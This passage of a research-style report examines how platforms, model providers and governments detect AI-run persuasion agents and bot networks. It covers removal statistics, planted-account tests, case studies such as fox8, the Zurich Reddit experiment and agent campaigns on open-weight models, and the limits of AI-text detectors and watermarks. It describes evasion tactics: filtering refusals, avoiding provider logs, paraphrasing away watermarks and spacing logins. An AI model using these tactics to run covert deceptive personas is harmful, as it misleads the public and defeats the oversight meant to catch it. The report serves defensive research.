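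Whether an agent leaves a trace also depends on what it does. Four of the five traces that Luceri and colleagues used come from reshares, links and hashtags, and an agent that only replies to people in its own words may produce none of those four. Sybil detection would not help much either, because a single agent has no cluster of fake friends and its ties may all be with real people. A lone agent's text or timing could still reveal it, but finding those signs again means examining one account.

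### Proposals for detecting swarms

Most proposals for detecting groups of AI agents extend the methods above. In their paper on malicious AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms continuously scan live traffic for unusual coordination and that the scanning be publicly audited. They also propose "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. An international network of researchers and civil-society groups would pool evidence, and defenders would test their detectors on simulated swarms to keep up with new tactics.

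These proposals are based on the assumption that agents with a common objective will leave a common pattern. An Indiana University professor from the group behind Botometer argues that they will in an article republished by Stuff, and expects the pattern to appear in the agents' timing, their movement through the network and how their stories develop. The Southern California simulation supports the idea for agents that do not try to hide, but Schroeder and colleagues themselves expect operators to train swarms to imitate the statistics of genuine grassroots movements.

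The Telegram results are a reason for caution about labels on individual posts. A shield sensitive enough to catch quiet campaigns could mark many genuine channels as probable swarms, and could do so far more often in some political communities than in others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that anyone who uses such a detector report its errors separately for each community. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to let its owner contest the decision.

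Platforms hold the data, so they would have to run most of these systems, but they may be reluctant to do so. Luceri told Ballon that aggressive detection could reduce the number of active users, which a platform's business depends on.

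## How platforms remove networks and how much they miss

Platforms remove fake accounts in two ways. Automated systems delete them in bulk, often within minutes of their creation. Investigators look for particular operations and remove all the accounts in each one at once, in a takedown. Takedowns remove far fewer accounts. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, gives sizes for 12 covert networks, which had 470 Facebook accounts in total.

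An operator that creates thousands of persuasion agents has to get past the automated systems, while one that runs a few well-prepared accounts is more likely to be caught by the investigators.

### Bulk removal

In a filing under the European Union's disinformation code, Meta reported acting on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts made up 4 percent of daily users in the third quarter and 5 percent in the fourth. Earlier totals also varied. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted on 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024 and 687 million in the second quarter of 2025.

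The total can rise without any improvement in detection. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* attributes the swings to the unpredictable way attackers create accounts, and the total excludes the millions of attempts the company blocks every day. It would fall if Meta blocked more accounts at registration, and rise if one spammer retried a thousand times. It also includes harmless cases, such as a personal profile for a pet.

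Meta told the committee that it had found 99.9 percent of the fake accounts it acted on in the fourth quarter before any user reported them. This figure leaves out the fake accounts that nobody noticed, so it doesn't measure recall, which is the share of all fake accounts that Meta found. If there were 2,000 fake accounts, of which Meta found 999, users reported one and nobody noticed the other 1,000, the figure would be 99.9 percent but recall would be about 50 percent.

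The estimated share of daily users that are fake is a better measure of what Meta misses, because it covers accounts that are still active. At 5 percent, there would be 50 million fake accounts for every billion daily users. The estimate still depends on Meta recognising a fake account when it checks one, so it would count a sufficiently convincing persona as a genuine user. It also cannot be compared with the 3 percent that Social Media Today reported for the end of 2024, because that was a share of monthly users.

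In the 2026 edition of its enforcement report, Meta also put precision at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, which means roughly one action in 11 on Facebook was a mistake. These figures are averages across every kind of violation, including nudity and violence, so the error rate for fake accounts could be quite different.

### What investigators can see

Outside researchers work mostly from posts, profiles and public connections. Platforms also have records of each account's devices, IP addresses, registration details and advertising payments. These records can link accounts that appear unrelated in public. In one giveaway scam that Meta removed in 2026, the accounts claimed to be in many countries, but a disproportionately large share of them were run from a small number of devices.

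Registration data matter most for accounts that have not done anything yet. Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. It believes someone was storing them until they looked old enough to use in scams. The accounts had few or no posts and connections, so classifiers that rely on behaviour had little or no data to use. Meta found them through unusual patterns at registration and their names, many of which were unpronounceable strings of repeated Hindi consonants. A more careful operator would have used plausible names, which any language model can generate.

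Operators know about these private signals and try to hide them. Meta describes an Iranian network whose members posed as Americans and connected only through IP addresses in the United States and Canada. Another network used separate devices for each of its invented news brands, and a Russian network registered phone numbers from the countries where its personas supposedly lived. Meta still found all three, even though each had hidden some of the signals.

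Some investigations begin with information from outside the platform. Meta found one fraud network by investigating email addresses supplied by the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center, an American organisation. It learned of the operation behind the fictitious International Burke Institute through OpenAI.

### What a list of caught networks can show

Meta found some use of generative AI in every covert influence network it disclosed in August 2026. Uses ranged from creating profile photographs to automatically producing text, images and video, and one commercial network in Israel used an AI provider's interface to write comments at scale. Meta still concludes that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective", because it identified the networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis.

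Meta's conclusion may be correct, but a list of caught networks cannot establish it. Suppose Meta caught 12 such networks. If 15 were active on its platforms, its recall was 80 percent, and if 120 were active, its recall was 10 percent, but it would publish the same list in either case. Investigators who search for suspicious behaviour will also find networks that behaved suspiciously, so the list leaves out the operations that behaved normally, which would be the evidence against Meta's claim.

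The finding about AI has the same problem, because the networks Meta missed may use AI more skilfully than the ones it caught, or in ways Meta cannot recognise.

The list does show that using AI is not enough to hide an operation. Twelve networks used it and were still exposed by something else, although Meta needed OpenAI's help with at least one of them. In a different chapter, on attempts to misuse its own models for hacking, Meta acknowledges that "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look". It also says that it has not yet seen attackers make extensive use of AI agents that plan and act by themselves, and that defenders will probably not keep their advantage indefinitely.

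Comparing two separate searches would give a better estimate of recall. If outside researchers found 20 networks without Meta's help, and Meta had already found 12 of them, Meta's recall on those networks would be 60 percent. Its recall on all networks would probably be lower, because both sides look for similar mistakes and so are likely to find the same careless networks and miss the same careful ones.

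X disclosed a much larger removal on 27 August 2026. It said it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, and that 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, for example by blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China or what the other accounts were doing.

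Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, checked part of the claim by searching an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag from X's published screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. By comparison, X's announcement had 3.2 million views within days.

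If the other accounts were similar, X stopped the campaign before anyone saw it. But Linvill could find only accounts that X had already suspended. We cannot tell from his search or the figure of 200,000 how many accounts X missed.

### Tests with planted accounts

Testers can measure recall if they buy or create the fake activity themselves, because they then know which accounts a platform should remove. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has run such tests since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest, run between September and November 2025.

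The team registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and used them to publish 126 non-political posts. It then paid ten commercial providers for likes, comments, shares, views and followers. For €252 it received about 100,000 fake interactions and identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered them. The table shows how many of those accounts the platforms had removed after five weeks, and how much of the fake engagement was still online after four weeks.

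| Platform | Fake accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement still online, 2024 | Engagement still online, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | Not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 100% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

The platforms removed an average of 50 percent of the purchased accounts, compared with 13 percent in 2024. This average gives each platform equal weight, and it would be 43 percent without VKontakte, a Russian social network. Both figures are far higher than in any earlier round.

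Bluesky removed more than half of the fake accounts but left all of their engagement in place. When the team reported a sample of the accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed only 2.5 percent.

A platform's performance also varied with the type of activity. TikTok removed the fewest accounts, but none of the fake comments that the team ordered for paid advertisements appeared there. On Instagram, the team received more than three times as many comments as it had ordered.

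These figures measure recall for cheap bots that sell engagement, and platforms could catch a larger or smaller share of persuasion agents. Platforms may work harder to remove political operations than fake likes on harmless posts, and Meta says it prioritizes accounts that seek to cause harm. But bots that serve many customers should be easier to detect than a single agent that holds ordinary conversations. In the same report, the company Cyabra describes newer fake accounts that rarely interact with each other and instead write relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers, whereas the purchased bots were of the older kind. The test did not measure false positives, so it is unclear how many genuine users X removed along with 82 percent of the bots.

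The team's posting accounts more closely resemble persuasion agents, though there were only four per platform. Two months after the start, Bluesky had removed all four and X had removed two. The team also built a system in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote posts and other software published them. Once set up, it ran on every platform without human help.

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame had tested automated posting more directly a year earlier. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) reports their test of whether platforms enforce their own rules on bots. The researchers created accounts by hand on eight platforms, then had a program log in through an ordinary web browser and publish material generated by GPT-4o or an image model. They checked the posts from 10 June to 31 July 2024.

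| Platform | Result |
|---|---|
| X, LinkedIn, Mastodon | Posted at the first attempt; no action followed |
| Reddit | Posted in the team's own forum, where the bot broke no rules |
| TikTok | Posted after the team spaced out logins to reduce tests for humans |
| Facebook, Instagram | Three accounts suspended; the fourth posted and survived |
| Threads | Lost access with the first three Instagram accounts; the fourth needed one phone check |

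Facebook and Instagram each caught three of four accounts, so the paper overstates its findings when it concludes that all eight platforms failed to detect and prevent the bots. That conclusion also rests on one surviving bot per platform. A platform that caught 95 percent of such bots would still miss one in 20, so a single survivor shows that evasion is possible but not how often it works.

For ethical reasons, the bots did not interact with anyone, and their posts contained little more than the word "test". The platforms therefore had only an automated browser and a new account to detect, with no persuasive text, conversations or coordination.

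The researchers suspect that Meta's systems suspended the accounts because of repeated logins in quick succession, and perhaps because of missing profile pictures. If so, an operator could learn to avoid both mistakes after losing a few accounts. A detector that catches three accounts in four may only delay a persistent operator, even though it stops careless ones.

### Doppelganger after four years of removals

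Doppelganger is a Russian influence operation that Meta first reported in 2022 and was still removing in 2026. It initially copied the websites of well-known news organisations and filled the copies with false articles. EU DisinfoLab documents that the operators also ran openly pro-Russian sites, including one that imitated a fact-checking service. Meta attributed the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations and IT company, among others.

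X often failed to remove covert accounts even after outsiders had detected them. Terroille, Lesser and colleagues' *Fool Me Once* found 1,366 pro-Russian posts, published by as many accounts between 4 and 28 June 2024, which other accounts then spread in replies. The researchers reported the posts to X in July through the procedure required by the Digital Services Act. Six weeks later, according to Euronews (2024), X had removed only one of the users behind the 623 posts that were still online. Nazari and Frühwirth's *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* identified another 959 posts from the operation in November and early December.

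The operation had also spread to Bluesky by January 2025, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. A month later, DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) described Doppelganger and a related operation as active in nine languages on four platforms, including TikTok and the meme site 9gag.

On Meta's platforms, Doppelganger became cruder. By late 2024 it mainly bought large numbers of advertisements with an image and a few words but no link, and it did not try to build an audience. Meta says its automated systems usually block these advertisements before anyone sees them. In late January 2026 the advertisements suddenly stopped for more than a month. They resumed in March, targeting Hungary before its election, and by late May the campaign was targeting France and Germany again.

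Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger started smaller campaigns that looked quite different. The Social Design Agency ran a network of 10 Facebook accounts and seven pages that posed as local news outlets and had about 1,300 followers. ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, used AI-generated personas to reach Armenians at home and abroad before Armenia's June election. That network had 25 Facebook accounts, and its pages had about 9,600 followers. In another campaign, ANO Dialog and a public relations firm distributed surveys with leading questions and advertised the answers as public opinion.

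Meta credits its own pressure for the decline in quality. That is plausible, since an operator that expects to lose its accounts within hours has little reason to invest in them. But Meta does not explain the pause, and the move to Hungary and back suggests that the timing partly followed elections and the wishes of the operation's clients. Only Meta knows how many advertisements it blocks, but Terroille and colleagues found at least 98 that had run in France, Germany, Poland and Italy in 2024.

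In spring 2026, attackers hijacked Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Russian propaganda. Clemson researchers linked the campaign to the Social Design Agency. Most of the stolen accounts were old and dormant, and Bluesky thinks the attackers probably used passwords leaked in data breaches, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign*. One account belonged to Pamela Wood, a political reporter in Baltimore. She was on holiday when Bluesky suspended it over a video she had not posted, according to The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026). Bluesky's detection was correct, but the suspension also locked out the account's innocent owner.

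The Clemson researchers identified the hijackings as part of Matryoshka, an operation that impersonates news organisations. It is less clear who runs Matryoshka than who runs Doppelganger. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* (August 2026) describes the operators as unknown and says that X acted against Matryoshka's posts only after researchers flagged them.

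Meta says that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Removing accounts leaves an operation's staff, contractors and funding in place, but the operation loses the followers those accounts had gathered. That loss is serious for a fake news outlet, which needs a returning audience. It matters less for a persuasion agent that needs only one conversation with each person, as long as its account survives until the conversation ends.

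## What exposed the language-model operations found so far

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers, companies and governments described at least nine operations that used generative AI to run fake accounts. Only one, the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, used the accounts mainly to argue with individual people to change their minds. The others mostly promoted websites, spread political messages or boosted other accounts, so they are weaker evidence about covert persuasion agents, but they still show which clues investigators have been able to use.

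### The fox8 botnet and its error messages

The earliest of these operations was discovered because its bots accidentally posted refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. The search covered October 2022 to late April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

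Even this phrase was a poor detector by itself. The researchers checked 100 of the 9,112 accounts and concluded that 76 probably belonged to people who were sharing ChatGPT's answers, so the phrase's precision was about 24 percent. But many of the bot-like accounts linked to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. In the full set, 1,140 accounts had linked to at least one of these sites. The researchers named the network fox8 after one of the sites.

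The operator had registered the sites on 8 and 9 February 2023, so it had been promoting them for at most 11 weeks when the search period ended. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, which suggests that the operator had bought or stolen them. They posted selfies copied from other websites, tweeted mainly about cryptocurrency, and replied to and retweeted each other.

The researchers found 1,205 revealing tweets, about one per account, although the accounts had tweeted about 150 times each on average. Four in five were refusals to write harmful or hateful content. Another 12 percent came from requests that ChatGPT could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter. A simple keyword filter would have stopped most of these tweets, and a model without safeguards would have produced few refusals. The researchers counted only accounts that had posted the phrase, so the botnet may have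 included others that never did.

With a threshold of 2.5 on its scale from 0 to 5, Botometer missed nearly all of the accounts. Yang and Menczer had both worked on Botometer, so they had little reason to make it look bad. They point out that its training predated ChatGPT's release.

They also tried two AI-text detectors. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave a near-zero probability of AI authorship even to the tweets in which the bots identified themselves as language models. OpenAI's detector scored those tweets very high, but its scores for the bots' other tweets covered the whole range.

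Averaging the OpenAI detector's scores over all of an account's tweets worked better. On a test set of 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 humans, the bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the humans 48.6. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84 but a high false positive rate. The humans' scores had a standard deviation of 9.7, so if they followed a bell curve, about a third of the humans scored above the threshold. The bots' standard deviation was only 2.6, which would put about 97 percent of them above it. These two rates give the reported F1.

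The researchers then applied the threshold to 1,986 random accounts that had tweeted in May 2023, and it flagged 815 (41 percent). They manually checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the 250 had scored highly because they had posted just one or two very short tweets, such as "thank you" or "amen".

Yang and Menczer argue that group methods could have found the fox8 botnet, because its accounts shared links and hashtags and interacted with each other. The shared links are weak evidence for this, because the researchers had used them to select the accounts. The interactions are better evidence. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts in a comparison group, even though the comparison accounts had all posted the same phrase about AI. But nobody tested whether a group detector could pick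 out fox8 among millions of other Twitter accounts.

### The undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView

The Zurich researchers were more careful. They ran their accounts on r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Jaidka and Ahmed. Language models wrote the comments, often under invented identities. In some cases another model first guessed the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person receiving the reply. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments in total, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed a collection of 1,532.

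In a message quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said they had manually reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. A reviewer would probably also have noticed a refusal like those that exposed fox8.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who wrote to them in March 2025 as a disclosure step in the study and sent a list of the accounts (CMV Mod Team, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, 2025). Reddit did not know about the experiment until afterwards either, according to its top lawyer, Ben Lee (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

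Reddit had nevertheless removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, according to Alpert and Adams (2025) in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. Alpert and Adams call the order of events unclear and ask why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain. But the list that the researchers sent already separated removed accounts from active ones, so Reddit had removed at least some of them before the moderators knew about the experiment.

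This is the only one of the nine cases in which outsiders know how many accounts there were. If the researchers' list was complete, Reddit caught 62 percent of them, a higher share than most platforms caught in the NATO centre's test with purchased bots. It is unclear which signals Reddit used. It may have reacted to something unrelated to persuasion or language models, such as how the researchers registered or logged in to the accounts.

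Removing most of the accounts also did not reveal the experiment. Reddit detected that individual accounts broke its rules, but did not learn that they belonged to one project or what the project was for. The 34 accounts averaged about 50 comments each over roughly four months, and the researchers completed the experiment despite losing accounts. An operator with the same losses and no duty to disclose could have continued with the remaining 13, which stayed active until after the moderators published the account names.

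Nobody knows how many people read the comments. Reddit later banned all the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

### Two operations exposed by the company that supplied the model

An operator that uses a commercial model sends its instructions to the company that runs the model. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that it had banned a commercial influence service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on social media for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

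In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that promoted the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how people in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts and replies for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They told the model to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian, an instruction that OpenAI could see but readers of the posts could not.

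OpenAI's investigation started with the AI-generated posts, which led to the institute's website and a set of Telegram channels. ChatGPT had not written the articles on the website. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site also listed prominent scholars as its experts. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that they included at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of the three had heard of the institute.

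An article on the website called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light" in place. A language model would be unlikely to make that mistake, so ChatGPT helped the operators avoid this kind of clue. But using it also put their instructions in OpenAI's records, and OpenAI connected those instructions to the rest of the operation.

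OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which removed seven Facebook accounts, nine pages and eight Instagram accounts. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertising there, but only about 200 accounts followed the pages and another 200 followed the Instagram accounts. The Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but only some promoted the institute, and only occasionally. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of the third level on a six-level impact scale, meaning it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

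The operators had registered the website in February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI's announcement. According to Brandt, the site was still publishing a week after the announcement. The institute had issued an angry, unsigned statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

### Investigations by Meta and by governments

Meta found the largest Israeli network described in its August 2026 report through its own investigation. The network had 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Some posed as local news outlets, religious organisations or activists in countries including France, Togo, Angola and Australia. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under their posts, to get the posts shown to more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta believes they worked for several clients.

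About 32,500 accounts followed the pages and 248,000 followed the Instagram accounts. These are the largest audiences measured for any of the nine operations, but some of the followers may have been the network's own automated accounts, and the figures do not show whether the real followers changed their minds.

Other organisations may also have investigated this network. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes how BlackCore, an Israeli company, trained government employees in Angola and helped them launch an influence operation. Press reports also linked BlackCore to campaigns around the French municipal elections of March 2026, and the French government's watchdog on election interference published two reports that June. The network Meta found targeted the same elections and also operated in Angola. That overlap suggests BlackCore may have run it,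 but Meta has not named the company.

Governments exposed an earlier Russian operation, a bot farm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) announced that American authorities had seized two domain names and searched 968 accounts on X. The state broadcaster RT had developed the bot farm, and the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic intelligence agency, had operated it. They used AI to invent profiles, many of supposed Americans, and promoted the Russian government's positions through the accounts.

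After investigators identified the bot farm's accounts, X suspended those that were still active. The word "remaining" in the announcement implies that some were already gone, but only these last suspensions are attributed to X. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies also published a technical description of the software so that platforms and researchers could look for it elsewhere. All of this happened after governments knew about the bot farm, so it doesn't show what first drew their attention to it.

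### Agents built on downloadable models

In September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns from China, Iran and Israel that used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. The agents ran on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without the developer seeing what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have found these campaigns the way they found operations on their own services.

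The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that the agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled the profiles with false information about politics and current events. American officials told the New York Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. These operations are a step towards the fully autonomous swarms that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe, although the public evidence does not show how much people still directed the campaigns.

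American intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. This attribution doesn't show which signal first made the accounts look suspicious.

IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, was founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. According to the Times, it ran about 1,000 accounts to manipulate political discussion before Israel's elections, using agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

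IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to detect that misuse. He confirmed that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and let agents control them, and that the agents commented on posts to boost engagement, with little success. The dispute is therefore mainly about the company's purpose. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with an attempt to stir up argument or build an audience. In either case, readers did not know that software had written the comments.

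Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 purchased accounts worked. This would be a considerable success for automated detection if platforms had disabled the rest, but it would not be evidence about detection if the seller had supplied dead accounts.

Meta may also have found the Iranian network in the Times investigation. That network posed as Americans, according to the Israeli news site Walla (2026). Meta's August report describes an Iranian network of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that did the same, with personas such as students and graphic designers in San Diego and Atlanta. The accounts tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of collaborating with them, and about 79,400 accounts followed the network on Instagram. Meta found this network through an internal investigation but has not said whether it is the one in the Times report.

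### Which signals exposed the nine operations

The table lists what exposed each operation as a whole. It leaves out signals that may have led a platform to remove individual accounts without recognising the operation behind them.

| Operation | Known accounts | What exposed it | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | 1,140 | Operator error: refusal messages, together with links to the same websites | 74 followers per account on average, about 14 of them other fox8 bots |
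| Russian bot farm, 2024 | 968 | Government investigation | Unknown |
| Zurich experiment, 2024–25 | 34 | Disclosure by the researchers | More than 1,500 comments; number of readers unknown |
| Influence service using Claude, 2025 | More than 100 | Provider records | Interactions with tens of thousands of real accounts |
| Israeli network, 2026 | 1,259 on Facebook and Instagram | Platform investigation | 32,500 followers of its pages and 248,000 on Instagram |
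| International Burke Institute, 2026 | 15 on Facebook and Instagram | Provider records | About 400 followers on Meta's platforms; 10,000 to 20,000 on typical Telegram channels |
| IntelEye, 2026 | About 1,000 working | Investigation by intelligence agencies and security experts | Unknown; the company reports little success |
| Chinese agent campaign, 2026 | Unknown | Investigation by intelligence agencies and security experts | Unknown |
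| Iranian agent campaign, 2026 | Unknown | Investigation by intelligence agencies and security experts | Unknown; 79,400 Instagram followers if it is the network Meta found |

Government or intelligence investigations exposed four of the nine operations, provider records exposed two, and operator error, a platform's investigation and voluntary disclosure exposed one each. One of the first four would count as a platform's discovery instead if the Iranian network Meta found is the same as the one in the Times report. No text or account classifier is publicly credited with exposing any of the nine.

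Some of these labels simplify what happened. Yang and Menczer needed the websites the accounts had in common to separate fox8's bots from people quoting ChatGPT, and OpenAI followed posts to a website and Telegram channels. In both cases the first clue became much more useful because it led to other parts of the operation.

The measures of reach are not comparable either, and none of them measures persuasion. A follower may never see a post, and a person who reads one good argument on Reddit may change their mind without following anyone.

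### Operations missing from the table

Nine cases are too few to estimate precisely how often each signal works. Even in a random sample of nine, finding none exposed by a classifier would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with classifiers exposing up to about 28 percent of such operations. These cases are not a random sample, and three of them come from a single newspaper investigation.

The table probably omits the crudest operations. If a platform's automated system blocks 500 AI-run accounts at registration, nobody has a campaign to describe, and the accounts are counted only in a total such as Meta's 1.1 billion. The table therefore probably understates what classifiers contribute.

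The most careful operations are missing too, and these matter more for persuasion agents. An operator could filter out refusals, run an open-weight model on its own computers, and use a few accounts that do not promote the same website. It would then avoid the mistakes that exposed fox8 and leave no records with a model provider. Platforms and intelligence agencies might still find it, but they would have fewer accounts and connections to examine.

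The Zurich experiment is the closest thing to direct evidence about such operations. Thirteen of its accounts were still active when the researchers identified them, and without that disclosure the experiment would probably not be in the table.

Other operations become known without anyone first spotting their accounts. Defense One (2025) reports that researchers learned through documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company founded by a state-affiliated research institute. According to the researchers, GoLaxy had run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan with a system for spreading propaganda on social media. The documents revealed the company's methods and clients, but a platform would still need to identify its accounts.

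## Whether the text gives an agent away

Every persuasion agent has to produce text, which is often the only data outsiders can still collect now that platforms have closed off much of the rest. An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text, using only that text.

### Three ways to recognise machine-written text

Trained classifiers learn to tell human text from machine text using labelled examples of both. Developers usually build them by further training a small language model such as RoBERTa. The classifier can pick up any regular difference between the two sets, including ones its developers never thought of. But it needs many examples. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) also note in *When Detection Fails* that classifiers trained on older models' output do not carry over well to newer models.

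Predictability tests use a language model to measure how probable each token (a word or a piece of one) in a text is, given the tokens before it. Language models tend to choose probable words, so their text is usually more predictable than human text. The simplest test averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. Binoculars, a stronger test, compares the measurements of two related models. Neither test needs machine-written examples for training, but both need a threshold set using suitable human text.

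Watermarks require the cooperation of whoever runs the model. In the best-known scheme, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token, and the model favours green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who has the rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the test for a text with n tokens, G of them green, is

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

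Suppose 70 percent of the tokens are green. In a text of 200 tokens, z is 5.7, and fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would reach that by chance. In a post of 20 tokens, z is only 1.8, and about 6 percent of ordinary posts would have at least that many green tokens.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) report in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that this scheme caught 99.8 percent of watermarked text on news articles, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. They point out that every major model would need a watermark, because an operator could otherwise choose one without it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out, because they control how the model generates text. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model repeatedly paraphrase watermarked passages, detection fell from 99.3 to 9.7 percent. They also showed that outsiders can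 learn enough about a watermark to imitate it, so a match is not conclusive.

### Why short posts are hard

All three methods add up weak evidence from many tokens, and an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out what this does to a threshold that someone has set on longer text:

false positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

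Here n₀ is the length used to set the threshold, z is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the human average at that length, and Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of human passages of 200 tokens flags 5 percent at 100 tokens and 12 percent at 50.

The formula assumes that human text has the same average score at every length. This held for Binoculars when Janga and Zhan tested it on encyclopaedia articles, news and product reviews. With a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of human passages at 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 29 percent at 10 tokens. The simple log-probability test flagged only 1 percent at 10 tokens, because short human passages scored as less predictable than long ones.

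Setting a separate threshold for each length corrects the false positive rate, but it cannot add evidence. The table shows how much machine text the two tests caught with about 5 percent false positives at every length:

| Length in tokens | Log-probability test | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 11% |
| 20 | 5% | 13% |
| 50 | 10% | 22% |
| 100 | 21% | 29% |
| 200 | 36% | 59% |

The log-probability test does no better on posts of 10 or 20 tokens than flagging them at random. Janga and Zhan estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80 percent of machine text, and they recommend that detectors return no result when a text is too short. An agent that writes long arguments is therefore easier to detect than one that posts single sentences.

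### Detectors built for social media

Training a classifier on realistic posts helps a great deal. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) collected 73,521 real messages from 36 Reddit forums and Telegram channels. A language model wrote a profile of each author from earlier messages, and two other models then replied in the author's place at about the same length. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and generated messages in 17 languages. Both messages in a pair answer the same thread, so a classifier cannot succeed just by learning which topics the humans discussed, as it could with the "earthquake" collection.

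Existing detectors had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.70 on single messages, while classifiers trained on the pairs reached 0.96 to 0.97. The best classifier's AUC varied with the conditions:

| Condition | AUC |
|---|---|
| Under 50 characters | 0.92 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.99 |
| Written by the smaller model (Gemma) | 0.98 |
| Written by the larger model (Qwen) | 0.96 |
| Model saw only the author's profile | 0.99 |
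| Model also saw the author's similar past conversations | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.73 |
| Each of the other 16 languages | 0.93–0.98 |

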